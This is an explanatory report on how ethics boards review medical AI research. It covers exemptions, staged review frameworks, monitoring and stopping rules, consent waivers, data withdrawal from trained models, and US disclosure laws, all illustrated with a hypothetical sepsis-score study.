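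Griot and colleagues chose not to measure patient outcomes because they thought the necessary controlled study was inappropriate for a first deployment. That choice is reasonable for 28 doctors but harder to defend for more than a thousand users. The hospital had little other evidence of how often the model was wrong. During the pilot, doctors rated only 47 of the 815 answers they could have rated, and 22 of those ratings were negative. One doctor reported that the model had described a patient as a candidate for palliative care, though this was nowhere in the record. The doctors were considering palliative care but had not written it down.

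In the United States, the same project might have counted as research. Griot and colleagues set out to study how doctors adopted the tool, and they offer their system as "a replicable model" for other hospitals, which sounds like a contribution to generalizable knowledge.

### Company tests that no board sees

Companies also test health software on people without going to an ethics board. WHO gives the example of a company that records how users respond to an experimental chatbot and uses the results to improve it. The company may see this as product development and never ask a board whether it is research. If it does ask, the board may decide the work is quality control, which is outside its remit.

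In the United States, the FDA's rules close part of this gap, but they do not cover software that falls outside the definition of a device. If no federal money is involved, the Common Rule does not normally apply either. WHO notes that research on AI for health insurance or hospital administration is also unlikely to be reviewed by a board, even though a biased tool could do harm there.

A company and a university can also divide a study so that neither submits it for review. In the best-known example, Facebook changed what users saw in their news feeds to test whether this affected the emotions in their own posts, and a Cornell University researcher worked on the results. Facebook said it had reviewed the study internally. Cornell's board decided it had nothing to review, because the researcher was only analysing data Facebook had already collected. That study involved neither AI nor patients,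 but a health company and a university could split an AI study in the same way.

Many companies have internal ethics committees or pay commercial boards to review their work. WHO says these may be a poor substitute, and that many large technology companies have disbanded their AI ethics teams or given them lower priority in recent years. The amount of unreviewed testing is unknown. The company behind the sepsis model said in early 2024 that it had 60 uses of AI for clinical care in development, but WHO does not establish how many went through ethics review.

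### No one knows how many projects go unreviewed

There appears to be no published count of how many AI projects boards exempt or class as non-research. SACHRP's statement that only a subset needs review comes from reading the rules, not from counting projects. Boards' own files would give an incomplete count, because researchers sometimes decide for themselves that they don't need to apply. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* is an example, and the decision was reasonable because the study used only public records about products.

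Institutions can classify the same project differently. *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States* used algorithms to find patients with these diseases in health records, and names six institutions that handled the ethics review. Four decided that the work did not involve human subjects, while two treated it as research under a board's oversight. The boards may have applied the same rules correctly to different facts, because the institutions did not all do the same work. The University of Southern California developed the first algorithms, whereas Washington University in St. Louis reported only summary statistics.

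### Should boards review more?

The argument for extending board review to quality improvement and routine use is that a wrong alert harms a patient in the same way whether or not the hospital calls its project research. WHO discusses sorting AI research by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does for AI products, but does not commit to this approach. Boards would examine the riskiest projects closely, and the others might go through a faster procedure. WHO also warns that AI research can become a commercial product in as little as 12 months, which leaves little time to correct mistakes that reviewers missed.

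The most practical objection is the number of tools. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 331 of them that year, and hospitals use many AI tools that are not on its list. Each product could also require many reviews. Epic's revised sepsis model would have had 95 if every organisation using it had reviewed it separately. Many board members are volunteers, and WHO fears that overloaded boards will treat reviews as a formality.

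Delaying a tool that would have improved care can also harm patients. *Gathering speed and countering tensions in the rapid learning health system* argues that judging every attempt to learn from care by the ethics of research alone can weaken a hospital's duty to improve that care. AI tools also need frequent updates, and waiting for a board to review each one could leave a faulty version in use longer.

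Many boards also lack members who understand AI, according to WHO. Training would solve only part of the problem because, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues note, boards focus on individual participants rather than groups. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes a different body, a hospital unit that continuously monitors algorithms and updates them when their performance declines.

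These objections are convincing reasons not to send every tool to an ethics board. A board would probably not have found the bias in the cost-based risk score, because boards do not normally compare a tool's scores with patients' actual health.

The objections are much weaker when a tool has had no independent test and staff will use it for decisions that could seriously harm patients. A hospital could require that such a tool be introduced only as part of a study designed to produce generalisable knowledge, which an ethics board would have to review under the existing rules. This would affect far fewer tools and would produce evidence that other hospitals could use. But someone in the hospital has to recognise that the tool is untested before staff start relying on it, and the Common Rule does not assign anyone that responsibility.

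## What an ethics board asks and what it can see

An ethics board judges the projects that reach it mainly from documents the researchers have written. Its members rarely run the software themselves, so they are better placed to spot flaws in the plan than in the model. WHO notes that a board may have no way to measure how well a tool holds up over time unless the researchers have already tested this and disclosed the results.

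In a hypothetical study, a hospital wants its own sepsis score. Its researchers plan to train a model on the records of 200,000 past admissions, run it on live patient data for six months without showing clinicians its output, and then hold a trial with 4,000 patients in which nurses see the alerts for a randomly chosen half. The first two steps might be exempt from review, but in this example the board examines all three.

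### The approval criteria

Under the Common Rule, a board may approve a study only if it meets seven criteria. The University of Washington explained in 2025 how its board applies them to AI research at its medical school. For each criterion, the table gives one question a board might ask about the sepsis study.

| Criterion | Question about the sepsis study |
|---|---|
| Researchers minimise the risks | Will nurses keep up their usual checks on patients with low scores? |
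| The risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge | Could false alarms draw nurses away from sicker patients? |
| The selection of participants is fair | Do the records cover all the groups the hospital treats? |
| Researchers obtain informed consent or qualify for a waiver | Whom will they ask: patients, nurses or both? |
| Researchers document consent or qualify for a waiver | Do participants have to sign a form? |
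| Researchers monitor the data to keep participants safe | Who looks for missed cases, and how often? |
| Researchers protect privacy and confidentiality | Could someone extract a patient's details from the trained model? |

Accuracy is not one of the board's criteria, but an inaccurate model concerns the board if its errors could hurt participants, or if the study is so poorly designed that it exposes people to risk for nothing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the board counts only the risks that the research adds, not those of treatment the participants would receive anyway. Some patients in both halves of the trial will die of sepsis, and the board has to ask whether the alerts could add to those deaths, for example because nurses watch patients with low scores less closely.

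Bias is not on the list either. The University of Washington deals with it mainly under fair selection, by checking whether researchers have ways to find and reduce bias in the data and the model's design. This stretches a criterion about who takes part in a study, and the people a biased model harms most may never take part in one.

### What the researchers tell the board

The main document a board sees is the protocol, the researchers' plan for the study. Some universities now also require a form about AI. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) prompts researchers to explain risks such as bias and hallucinations, and how they will tell participants about the AI. The university says the form only gets the right information to the board at the start, without changing what the board expects.

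Huang (2026), a radiology researcher who reviews AI studies for Emory University's board, gives more detailed advice in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, a set of slides that is not official Emory policy. Huang asks researchers to name the actual method instead of writing "algorithm" or "machine learning", and to say whether the model stays fixed or keeps learning, where it runs, who sees its output and what those people will do with it.

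For the sepsis study, the description "an algorithm will identify high-risk patients" is close to useless. A better one would specify that the model is fixed and runs on the hospital's own server, that ward nurses get an alert above a stated threshold, and that a doctor decides whether to give antibiotics.

*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers write down a tool's limits before development begins. The statement covers what the tool does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions it must not be used for. In one example, surgeons may use a tumour-outlining tool to plan operations on adults, but not in emergencies, for children or to assess patients after surgery. The sepsis team might write that the score is for adult wards and that staff must never use a low score to rule out sepsis. If the team later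 wants to use the score in the children's ward, the board can point to the statement and ask for new evidence.

An ethics board that relies on disclosure needs researchers to know their study's weaknesses. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on two focus groups held in 2024 with 13 people who develop or study medical AI at five US academic institutions. Participants had picked up AI ethics informally, in some cases from journal reviewers who criticised their manuscripts. One said that without training they sometimes did not know what the problems were. Participants also wanted ethics boards to include someone who understands AI. More than half of the 13 were graduate students or research assistants, so experienced developers may know more. But students and assistants often do much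 of the work on a model, so the board needs them to recognise problems too.

Calling in an outside expert for every project would be slow, so Huang suggests it for a few situations:

- Participants talk directly to a chatbot that has no fixed script.
- The AI influences decisions about participants, such as their diagnosis or treatment.
- The AI can act on its own, or has access to clinical systems, in a way that could harm participants or expose their data.
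- Researchers plan to distribute a model trained on identifiable data, which may reveal information about the people in it.

The live sepsis trial clearly qualifies.

### Matching scrutiny to the stage of a project

The danger depends on how a study uses the software, so Eto and colleagues divide AI research into three stages according to how close the output comes to affecting people. They took the idea from international guidance on medical software, which separates studies that gather evidence without affecting patients from studies that change patients' care. Researchers add documents at each stage instead of producing them all at the start, and a project can return to an earlier stage if the model changes.

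The University of Washington uses a version of this framework and reviews only one stage at a time. Researchers have to submit a new application or a modification before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Sepsis study | What the board examines | Usual review at the University of Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | The model learns from old records | Data, scientific basis, privacy | Expedited |
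| 2. Testing | Silent evaluation | Accuracy, bias, barriers between the output and care | Expedited |
| 3. Real use | Nurses respond to alerts | Human control, monitoring, stopping rules | More often the full board |

Reviewers disagree about how closely to examine the training stage. Eto and colleagues say the board should check the scientific design and the assumptions behind it, as well as privacy protection. Huang would ask whether a problem affects participants and whether it could change what the board requires. If a model only analyses old scans and nobody uses the results in care, Huang regards its errors as mainly a scientific matter.

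Huang's approach fits the wording of the Common Rule better and leaves boards more time for riskier studies. But the two faulty risk scores described earlier both went wrong during training. One learned to predict cost instead of health, and the other when clinicians would start treating sepsis. A board member reading a protocol could have asked why the team had chosen that target, even without being able to calculate the damage. Asking at this stage takes little effort, and by the live trial the team may have spent years on the wrong target. A board that follows Huang should at least ask before any nurse sees an alert.

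Eto and colleagues also want boards to monitor what researchers claim. Finding patterns in old records does not show that a model helps anyone, so the sepsis team should not publish the training results as evidence that the score improves care.

At the testing stage, people may examine the output but may not act on it or enter it into a patient's record. Eto and colleagues recommend a stricter statistical review at this stage, including a plan for measuring subgroup performance. Before the team has any results, the board can ask how many patients with sepsis the evaluation will include from each group. In the earlier example, a score caught 4 of the 10 sepsis patients who did not speak the hospital's main language, or 40%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the result, runs from about 12% to 74%. The score could be nearly useless for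 these patients or almost acceptable. A longer evaluation would narrow the range, and it is much easier to extend one during planning than after the team has announced its results.

The framework is awkward for silent evaluations. Eto and colleagues say that testing may run alongside normal care without influencing it, but that it should be separate from live patient data and the electronic record system. Read strictly, that separation would rule out a silent evaluation of a sepsis score, which needs vital signs and laboratory results as they arrive. It would also hide problems that appear only in live data, such as results that reach the software an hour late. The sepsis study fits better in the ethics framework that McCradden and colleagues published in 2022, which makes silent evaluation its own stage between exploring old data and testing a tool in care.

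### Human oversight and stopping rules

In the live trial, mistakes can injure people. The MRCT Center, a clinical trials policy group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, published a guide for boards that have to review such studies. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) starts with seven questions:

1. Is the project research?
2. Does it involve human participants?
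3. Is the AI the thing under study, or does it only help to run the study?
4. What is known about the algorithm?
5. Has anyone analysed its risks?
6. Is the study exempt?
7. Does it involve more than minimal risk?

The sepsis trial tests the alerts themselves, so the board needs the results of the silent evaluation before it can answer the fourth question. The seventh question is harder because the answer depends on how nurses use the alerts. A board might call the risk minimal if the alerts only add to the usual checks, but if nurses are likely to rely on the score and check other patients less often, the risk is greater and the full board has to review the trial.

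The MRCT Center also suggests asking whether a person will make the decision before anyone acts on the output, how the study will protect that person's judgement, and what training staff will receive. These questions are sensible, but reassuring answers can mislead. For example, having a doctor confirm every alert may reduce false alarms, although automation bias could weaken the check. It does not help patients with sepsis whom the score fails to flag, because the doctor has no alert to examine. The board should ask how staff will find those patients.

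For studies of software in real use, Eto and colleagues want a monitoring plan that states which measures the team will track, how often it will check them, who is responsible, and what result would lead it to change, suspend or end the study. Staff must be able to override the software without penalty. The team should also plan for switching it off, since nurses who have relied on alerts for a year may have stopped looking for early signs of sepsis themselves.

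A stopping rule based only on deaths can look strict but would probably stop the trial too late. If 5% of the 4,000 patients develop sepsis, there will be about 100 cases in each half of the trial. Suppose 20 of these patients die in the half without alerts and 25 in the half with them. That increase would be worrying if it were real. But even if the alerts had no effect on deaths, chance would produce a difference of five or more in over 40% of such trials. The team could also track something that changes sooner and more often, such as how long patients with sepsis wait for antibiotics.

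If a model keeps learning during a trial, the version nurses use in the last month may differ from the one the board approved. The MRCT Center recommends agreeing in advance on when a change in performance will require going back to the board or reverting the software to an earlier version. Freezing the model for the whole trial is simpler, and the results then come from one version instead of several.

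The main weakness of the MRCT Center's guidance is that it rarely defines a good answer. For example, it has boards ask whether researchers have done "adequate validation testing" but sets no minimum accuracy or number of patients. This is understandable, since a single minimum would make little sense for both a sepsis score and a chatbot, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the board. The MRCT Center acknowledges that a board may not get complete information about a commercial algorithm, and advises boards to consult an expert.

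The two frameworks are also less independent than they look. The MRCT Center took its three stages from a 2024 paper by Eto and two colleagues, and Eto and one co-author sat on the task force that wrote the center's guide. The University of Washington then based its approach largely on the paper and the guide. Eto and colleagues cite the other two documents as signs that their framework is useful, but those documents partly reflect their own influence.

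### Harm to future patients

If the sepsis trial succeeds, the hospital may use the score for every patient, and a company may sell it to hundreds of other hospitals. The board's assessment largely excludes harm to those later patients. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks they are responsible for. The FDA's rules for boards, as reproduced on FindLaw, use the same wording.

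The same section lets boards count the importance of the knowledge a study may produce as a reason to approve it. The sepsis team can therefore argue that its trial might one day save thousands of lives elsewhere, but the regulation gives the board a reason to set aside a member's objection that the score might one day miss thousands of cases elsewhere. The University of Washington's guidance has a similar imbalance. Its board weighs the harm AI could do to individuals in a clinical setting against benefits that include broad improvements in medical care.

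There are good reasons for the exclusion. Almost any medical discovery could lead to harm, and a board that could refuse a study over its distant consequences might block research its members simply disliked. Boards also know little about how a product will sell or how other hospitals will use it. These reasons are weaker when the study tests software that could be on sale within a year in much the same form.

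A board can still address some of the problem by looking at the trial's benefits, which does not require predicting what other hospitals will do. If the training records contain few patients from a certain group, the trial will reveal little about that group, so the knowledge it produces is worth less. The board can ask the researchers to include more of these patients or make narrower claims.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review addresses the excluded risks. Bernstein and colleagues, who described it in 2021, made ethical reflection a condition of research funding. Eto and colleagues explain that the review covers risks to society and takes place before a project receives its funding. Reviewers and researchers go back and forth, and Eto and colleagues worry that this could cause delays at institutions with fewer resources than Stanford.

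Because the reviewers can withhold funding, they can influence researchers while plans are still easy to change. For the sepsis study, the reviewers could ask what will happen in hospitals with fewer nurses to answer alerts, which an ethics board might consider outside its job. But the Stanford review happens even earlier than ordinary ethics review, when there is no model to test. It can address only harms that someone foresees, and it does not replace an ethics board's protection of participants. A review tied to research grants also cannot cover a commercial tool that a hospital buys.

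### Reviewing too early, and often only once

WHO argues that the way ethics boards operate is poorly suited to AI research because they review studies too early, they are too decentralised to coordinate well, and private companies might not submit their research.

Early review is the most serious of these problems for the sepsis study. The board approves the silent evaluation before anyone knows the score's sensitivity on live patients, and the trial before anyone knows how nurses will respond. This is partly unavoidable, since studies are done to find out what nobody yet knows. But a model that does well on old records may be no better than existing care. WHO suggests boards could ask for more evidence before approving a study, such as a small study showing the idea works in practice.

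A board could also review a study again once results arrive, but US rules often don't require it to. The Code of Federal Regulations requires continuing review at least once a year for studies that need the full board. Studies eligible for expedited review don't need it unless the board decides otherwise. The University of Oregon says that most minimal-risk studies approved since January 21, 2019 no longer need continuing review.

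This means the board might approve the sepsis project's silent evaluation once and never look at it again. Eto and colleagues count annual review as a benefit of placing early AI work under a board, but they mean studies covered by the FDA's rules for boards. Under the Common Rule alone, annual review would happen only if the board asked for it. The University of Washington's practice of reviewing one stage at a time partly solves this problem, because the team has to return before it shows alerts to nurses, but it doesn't help if the model gets worse during a stage.

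Dropping routine reviews may have been reasonable, because an annual form for a study of old records protects few people and takes time that boards need for other work. For AI, it would be better to hold a review when the model changes to a new version or a result falls below a limit set in advance than to hold one every year. Boards can already require such reviews when they approve a study.

WHO criticises decentralised review because several boards reviewing the same study may give conflicting instructions. If four hospitals joined the sepsis trial, one board might insist on a stopping rule while another accepted the protocol without one. Some studies have no clear site, such as health research that a company conducts on social media in many countries. WHO mentions a partial remedy, FDA guidance that lets multicentre trials rely on one central board. A single board makes the rules consistent,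 but no other board is there to catch a flaw it misses.

WHO's point about companies is more about whether boards see their studies than how well boards review them. Companies may not submit a study because they want to protect trade secrets or move faster than a board can. Better questions and better-trained members will not help a board review a study it never receives.

### Evidence on what boards catch

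Before the inspectors criticised its chat tools, VA had tried to improve its ethics boards' review of AI research. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) describes extra questions for researchers that VA piloted in Washington, Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. Researchers had to explain how well their training data represented the patients the tool was meant for, how they would limit bias, and what decisions the AI would make. They also had to say whether the AI informed human decisions, drove them with human oversight or acted alone.

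The article's most detailed case is a study of a blood test for lung cancer. Both the sponsor and the project had "AI" in their names, but the protocol did not make clear whether the test used machine learning. The board asked the extra questions and, after several rounds of messages, learned that the sponsor had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew the study from that site and tried another, where the project also closed.

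The questions were useful in helping the board discover that a sponsor had described its study badly. Makridis and colleagues present this as evidence that the questions work, but there was no algorithm in which the board could have found a flaw.

The other results are limited. At the Kansas City hospital, four of seven AI studies went through the extra questions. Reviewers praised the questions, and one said the board had not previously looked at projects "from an AI perspective". Makridis and colleagues report that the questions made reviews easier and faster, but they give no survey figures, review times or comparison with similar studies reviewed without the questions. Several of the researchers worked at the VA institute behind the project. Eto and colleagues point out that the pilot did not show that the questions changed any decisions or protected participants better, and that reviewers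 had no criteria for judging whether an answer was good enough.

The same objection applies to Eto and colleagues' own framework. They presented it at more than 28 institutions and conferences between October 2024 and November 2025, and they say that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it. Their evidence that it helps consists of positive comments and reports that reviewers feel more confident, but reviewers can feel more confident and still miss the same flaws.

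In one case WHO describes, researchers wanted to detect depression from the voices of 25 adolescents already in treatment at a psychiatric clinic. The ethics board asked who would own the diagnostic tool, what would happen to the recordings, and whether the algorithm might keep data that could identify someone. WHO lists other questions the board could have raised, including whether 25 people were enough and whether the results would apply to anyone else. Another obvious question is how the researchers would measure false alarms. As WHO describes it, every participant had a diagnosis, so the study could not show how often the tool would wrongly flag a healthy teenager.

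In the study of microscope images mentioned earlier, the board did ask about clinical safety, specifically how the team would prevent anyone from using the output to make decisions about patients during the research. WHO added questions about whether the tool would work for all patient populations and how health workers would avoid automation bias. In both examples, WHO's added questions were largely about whether the tool would work and for whom, though two examples cannot show what boards usually miss.

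*Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (Haule, Mloka and Aboud, 2026) gives the clearest account of boards' limits. It draws on interviews with 15 members and 10 office heads from 10 ethics committees in Tanzania, conducted between October 2023 and June 2024. Only one of the 15 members was an information technologist. One office head said staff could check that forms were complete but lacked the capacity to judge algorithmic fairness or bias. Another called monitoring AI studies after approval "nearly impossible" with current resources. Committees were short of money even for ordinary work, and one member said some protocols waited two or three months for review.

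Haule and colleagues interviewed people about their committees but did not check any of the committees' decisions, so the committees may have caught more or less than the interviewees thought. Lack of money is also a bigger problem in Tanzania than at a rich American university, but WHO reports that ethics boards generally lack AI expertise.

In the United States, federal agencies inspect few boards, the congressional audit office found in 2023, so government inspections do not fill this gap. Researchers could test boards directly by giving them realistic protocols with known flaws and counting how many flaws they find. One protocol might define the start of sepsis as the moment a doctor orders antibiotics. Another might include too few patients from a minority group, or a stopping rule that could never take effect in time. Half the boards could use the extra AI questions and half their normal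 procedure. Some protocols should be sound, to show how often boards object to good studies.

Neither the VA pilot nor the Tanzanian interviews tested boards in this way. Eto and colleagues came close when they showed invented AI studies to groups of reviewers and encouraged them to think aloud about the risks. But they used the sessions to improve the framework and its presentation, and did not report how many problems the reviewers found.

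## Asking for consent and telling patients

Consent to research is a person's agreement to take part in a study. Consent to treatment is a patient's agreement to an operation, drug or test that a clinician has explained. Notice means telling people that AI is in use without asking them to decide anything. A hospital can put all three on one form, but a patient who signs for a hip replacement has not agreed to let a company train software on her X-rays.

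Ethics boards oversee consent to research. In ordinary care, courts and legislatures decide what doctors must tell patients, and hospitals can choose to tell patients more.

### When a board can waive consent

Section 46.116 of the Common Rule lets a board waive consent or change what researchers have to tell participants. CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations*, a California State University page with an older wording of the rule, gives four conditions:

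- The study poses no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- Where appropriate, researchers give participants more information afterwards.

The current rule adds a fifth condition for studies that use identifiable information, which is that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the identifying details.

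Researchers often misread the third condition. According to CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia, the research itself must be impracticable without a waiver, and it is not enough that asking for consent would be impracticable. Studies of old charts generally get a waiver. But if the team also plans to phone some of the patients to ask them a questionnaire, it can ask for consent during the call, and CHOP then considers it practicable to get consent for the whole study. CHOP also wants a thorough justification for a waiver when researchers will collect the data after applying to the board, because someone could ask those patients for consent.

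The hypothetical sepsis project shows how the conditions become harder to meet as a tool gets closer to patients. The case for a waiver is strong for the 200,000 old records, because many of the patients will have moved and those who answered a letter might differ from those who didn't. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), when researchers begin by searching existing files, boards generally waive consent if the information is not particularly sensitive, the researchers have a plan to keep it confidential, and the study would otherwise be impracticable. Some university hospitals tell all incoming patients that researchers may look at their records, and others let patients refuse.

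The silent evaluation uses the data of patients who are in the hospital at the time, so staff could ask them for consent. The researchers' best argument against requiring consent is that the sickest patients are often too confused to answer, and an evaluation without them would reveal little about the people who most need the score.

In the live trial of 4,000 patients, whether the board can waive consent depends mainly on how it judges the risk. If it considers the risk minimal, it can consider a waiver. It could also alter consent, for example by having staff tell every patient about the trial on admission and letting them opt out. If the risk is more than minimal, this waiver is unavailable. A board that underestimates the risk can therefore both review the trial too lightly and let researchers enrol patients without asking them.

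### Withdrawing data from a trained model

Removing a patient's data from a trained model is much harder than leaving a drug trial, where a participant can stop taking the pills. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers using all the records together, and deleting one record from the database afterwards doesn't change those numbers. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that record, but this can be expensive, and nobody is likely to do it for every withdrawal.

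The University of Washington requires consent forms for AI studies to state whether researchers will keep a participant's data after the participant withdraws, and what limits there are on removing it from the model. The forms must also state whether the data will be shared or sold, whether participants will get any of the profit, and whether the model will keep learning during the study.

The same problem has reached the courts outside medicine. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) describes a class action against Granola, which makes note-taking software for meetings. The plaintiffs allege that Granola trains AI on recorded conversations by default, and the company acknowledges in its privacy policy that nobody can extract the data after training.

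A promise that participants "may withdraw at any time" is therefore misleading in a training study. It would be more honest to tell them the date training starts. If the sepsis team starts training on 1 March, a patient who withdraws in February can keep her record out of the model. If she withdraws in May, the team can leave her record out of the next version, but nurses may go on using a version trained on it. One record among 200,000 has little effect on the predictions, but its use could matter a good deal to a patient who objects to a company profiting from her illness.

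### Does a doctor have to mention AI?

Suppose a doctor recommends surgery for prostate cancer and explains its benefits and risks, but does not mention that the recommendation came from an AI system. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, uses this example to ask whether the patient has given informed consent. About half of US states legally require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and the rest require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision.

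The argument against a duty to mention the AI runs as follows:

1. The law requires doctors to disclose information that meets one of these standards, not everything that influenced their advice.
2. Doctors rely on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and they don't have to list these influences.
3. An AI recommendation is another influence of the same kind.
4. Doctors therefore don't have to disclose it.

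The third premise is the weakest, and Cohen tests it by comparing AI with other things courts have required doctors to disclose. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey case, patients had a claim when someone other than the agreed surgeon operated. If staff adopt an AI's recommendations automatically, the software begins to look like a similar undisclosed substitute. In *Moore*, the California Supreme Court required doctors to disclose research or financial interests that might affect their judgement. That comparison fits best when a hospital has bought an AI tool to save money, and poorly when the aim was to improve care.

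In a Utah case, staff needed to move a badly injured child who was on a ventilator, and a hospital committee let them use a portable machine that was in the building for a sales demonstration. The machine failed on the way and the child died shortly afterwards. The appeals court held that a hospital authorising unfamiliar equipment should have its own duty to obtain informed consent. A sepsis score that nobody has tested on local patients is arguably unfamiliar equipment too. However, Cohen notes that the case has had little influence.

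Cohen does not think a doctor has to disclose a tool merely because nobody can explain how it works. Doctors recommend aspirin without explaining its mechanism, but they have good reason to believe it works. A patient would want to know if a doctor had consulted a horoscope, because the doctor would have no good reason to trust it. On this view, the duty to disclose a tool is strongest when the doctor lacks good reason to believe it works, as with the Epic sepsis model before anyone had independently validated it. But in that case the patient needs the hospital to test the tool or stop using it more than she needs to be told about it. Cohen similarly argues that requiring better testing directly would be simpler than using consent law to force it.

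Cohen concludes that US consent law usually does not require doctors to mention AI. A claim is more plausible if the patient asks about AI and the doctor misleads them, if the AI effectively makes the decision, if the tool serves a goal other than the patient's health, or if nobody has good reason to trust it. Even then, the patient normally has to prove that the undisclosed risk caused an injury and that they, or a prudent person in their position, would have chosen differently had they known. The law professor Sara Gerke took a similar view five years later in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), which describes the case law as limited.

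### The case for telling patients more

In Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), the law professor Michelle Mello and two Stanford colleagues, Char and Xu, give the main argument for treating AI differently from older decision aids, which doctors rarely mention to patients. The law requires doctors to disclose what is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. Surveys suggest that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it, so the use of AI may be material.

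The argument's weak step is assuming that patients who think differently would also decide differently. A patient can dislike the use of a sepsis score and still want the antibiotics. Cohen adds that surveys of real patients cannot settle what a "reasonable" patient would want, because deciding what is reasonable requires a judgement about which concerns the law should protect.

Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, pairs four objections to disclosure with four replies.

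| Against telling patients | For telling patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors don't usually disclose other decision aids | AI is different because it is material to patients |
| Patients care about a doctor's judgement, not how the doctor reached it | Knowing about the AI helps patients weigh the advice |
| Patients understand little about AI | Clinicians can explain it |
| Telling them may create distrust | Candour builds trust, and AI use will come out in a lawsuit anyway |

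On the first objection, *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* gives several reasons why using AI is unlike asking a colleague. The output may be impossible to explain, the evidence of benefit is inconsistent, and the software usually prompts clinicians to act when they haven't asked for advice. These differences are real, but older computer alerts also interrupt doctors uninvited. The reasons given are a better argument for disclosing some badly tested or intrusive tools than for a rule about AI in general.

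Clinicians can explain an AI tool to patients only if they know enough about it. A ward nurse may know that the sepsis score exists without knowing how often it misses patients. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, doctors worried that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to paperwork. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. The comparison works for a well-tested tool with a minor role, but hospitals often don't know how their software performs, whereas surgeons do know this about their sutures.

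Patients who reject a good tool's advice out of suspicion may be worse off, but if the tool is bad, their distrust is deserved, and not telling them about its use protects the hospital instead of them.

### Choosing between no notice, notice and consent

According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues oppose hospitals telling patients about every AI tool they use, because they consider it impractical and likely to overwhelm patients and erode trust. Mello recommends that a hospital set a policy for each tool based on the risk of physical harm, including the chance that an error will reach the patient, and on whether the patient can do anything useful with the information, such as opting out or behaving differently.

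The table applies these questions to three tools. The choices in the last column are a reasonable starting point for a hospital, before it checks what local law requires.

| Tool | Risk of physical harm | What the patient can do | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score | High if staff rely on it | Very little | General notice |
| Note-writing tool | Usually lower, but errors can persist in the record | Refuse the recording, check the note | Specific consent |
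| Chatbot for patients | Depends on the question | Doubt the answer, ask for a person | Notice during every conversation |

Asking patients to consent to the sepsis score would be nearly meaningless, because a feverish patient cannot judge the score and opting out would only remove a possible warning. The hospital could mention the score in its admission leaflet and publish details online. It needn't tell patients anything about a spelling checker or a tool that schedules cleaning.

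A patient can refuse the note-writing tool, however, and still receive care, because the doctor can type the notes instead. Mello's slides include a sample consent form for this kind of tool. Asking for consent once a year is not enough, because a patient may be willing to have a conversation about a sprained ankle recorded but not one about violence at home.

People who use a chatbot need to know that no clinician is answering, and how to reach one. A chat tool for staff, like those in the veterans' hospitals, needs a separate decision because patients never see it. If doctors use it to summarise records before surgery, its errors could cause serious harm, but patients can do little about them, so general notice is again the most that makes sense.

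Other proposals differ mainly in how many levels they have. Kusterbeck reports on guidance by Rose and Shapiro that also has three options, formal consent, notice or neither, and bases the choice on the burden of asking as well as the risk. *Patient expectations* adds a level called assent between notice and formal consent.

Mello says that a hospital that decides to tell patients it uses an AI tool should explain what the tool does, roughly how it works, what the clinician's role is, why the hospital believes the tool improves care, how the hospital monitors it (including for subgroups), and what choice the patient has. A hospital with no evidence of benefit and no subgroup figures cannot honestly provide all of this information. Drafting the notice might therefore do more good than giving it to patients, if the person drafting it can delay the launch.

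### What disclosure laws require

Some legislatures have acted before the courts. AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) reproduces a law that applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. Each message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email and must stay visible during an online chat. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

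The hospital doesn't have to include the disclaimer if a licensed health care provider reads and reviews the message. This large exception gives hospitals a reason to keep a clinician involved, which may protect patients better than a line of small print. But the law provides no way to measure how carefully the clinician reads. A tired doctor who approves 40 drafts in ten minutes may miss a wrong one, and the patient will not know to be suspicious.

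Texas has two laws on telling patients about AI. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 2025, requires health care practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommendations on treatment based on the patient's record. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* points out that the law does not specify how practitioners must do this. Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), passed as H.B. 149 and in effect since January 2026, is broader and applies whenever a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must tell the patient no later than the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

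| Law | Sepsis score | Note-writing tool | Chatbot for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | No disclosure | No disclosure for notes kept in the record | Disclaimer, unless a provider reviews each message |
| Texas S.B. 1188 | Disclosure | Disclosure if the tool suggests a diagnosis or treatment | Disclosure if a practitioner uses it for diagnosis or treatment |
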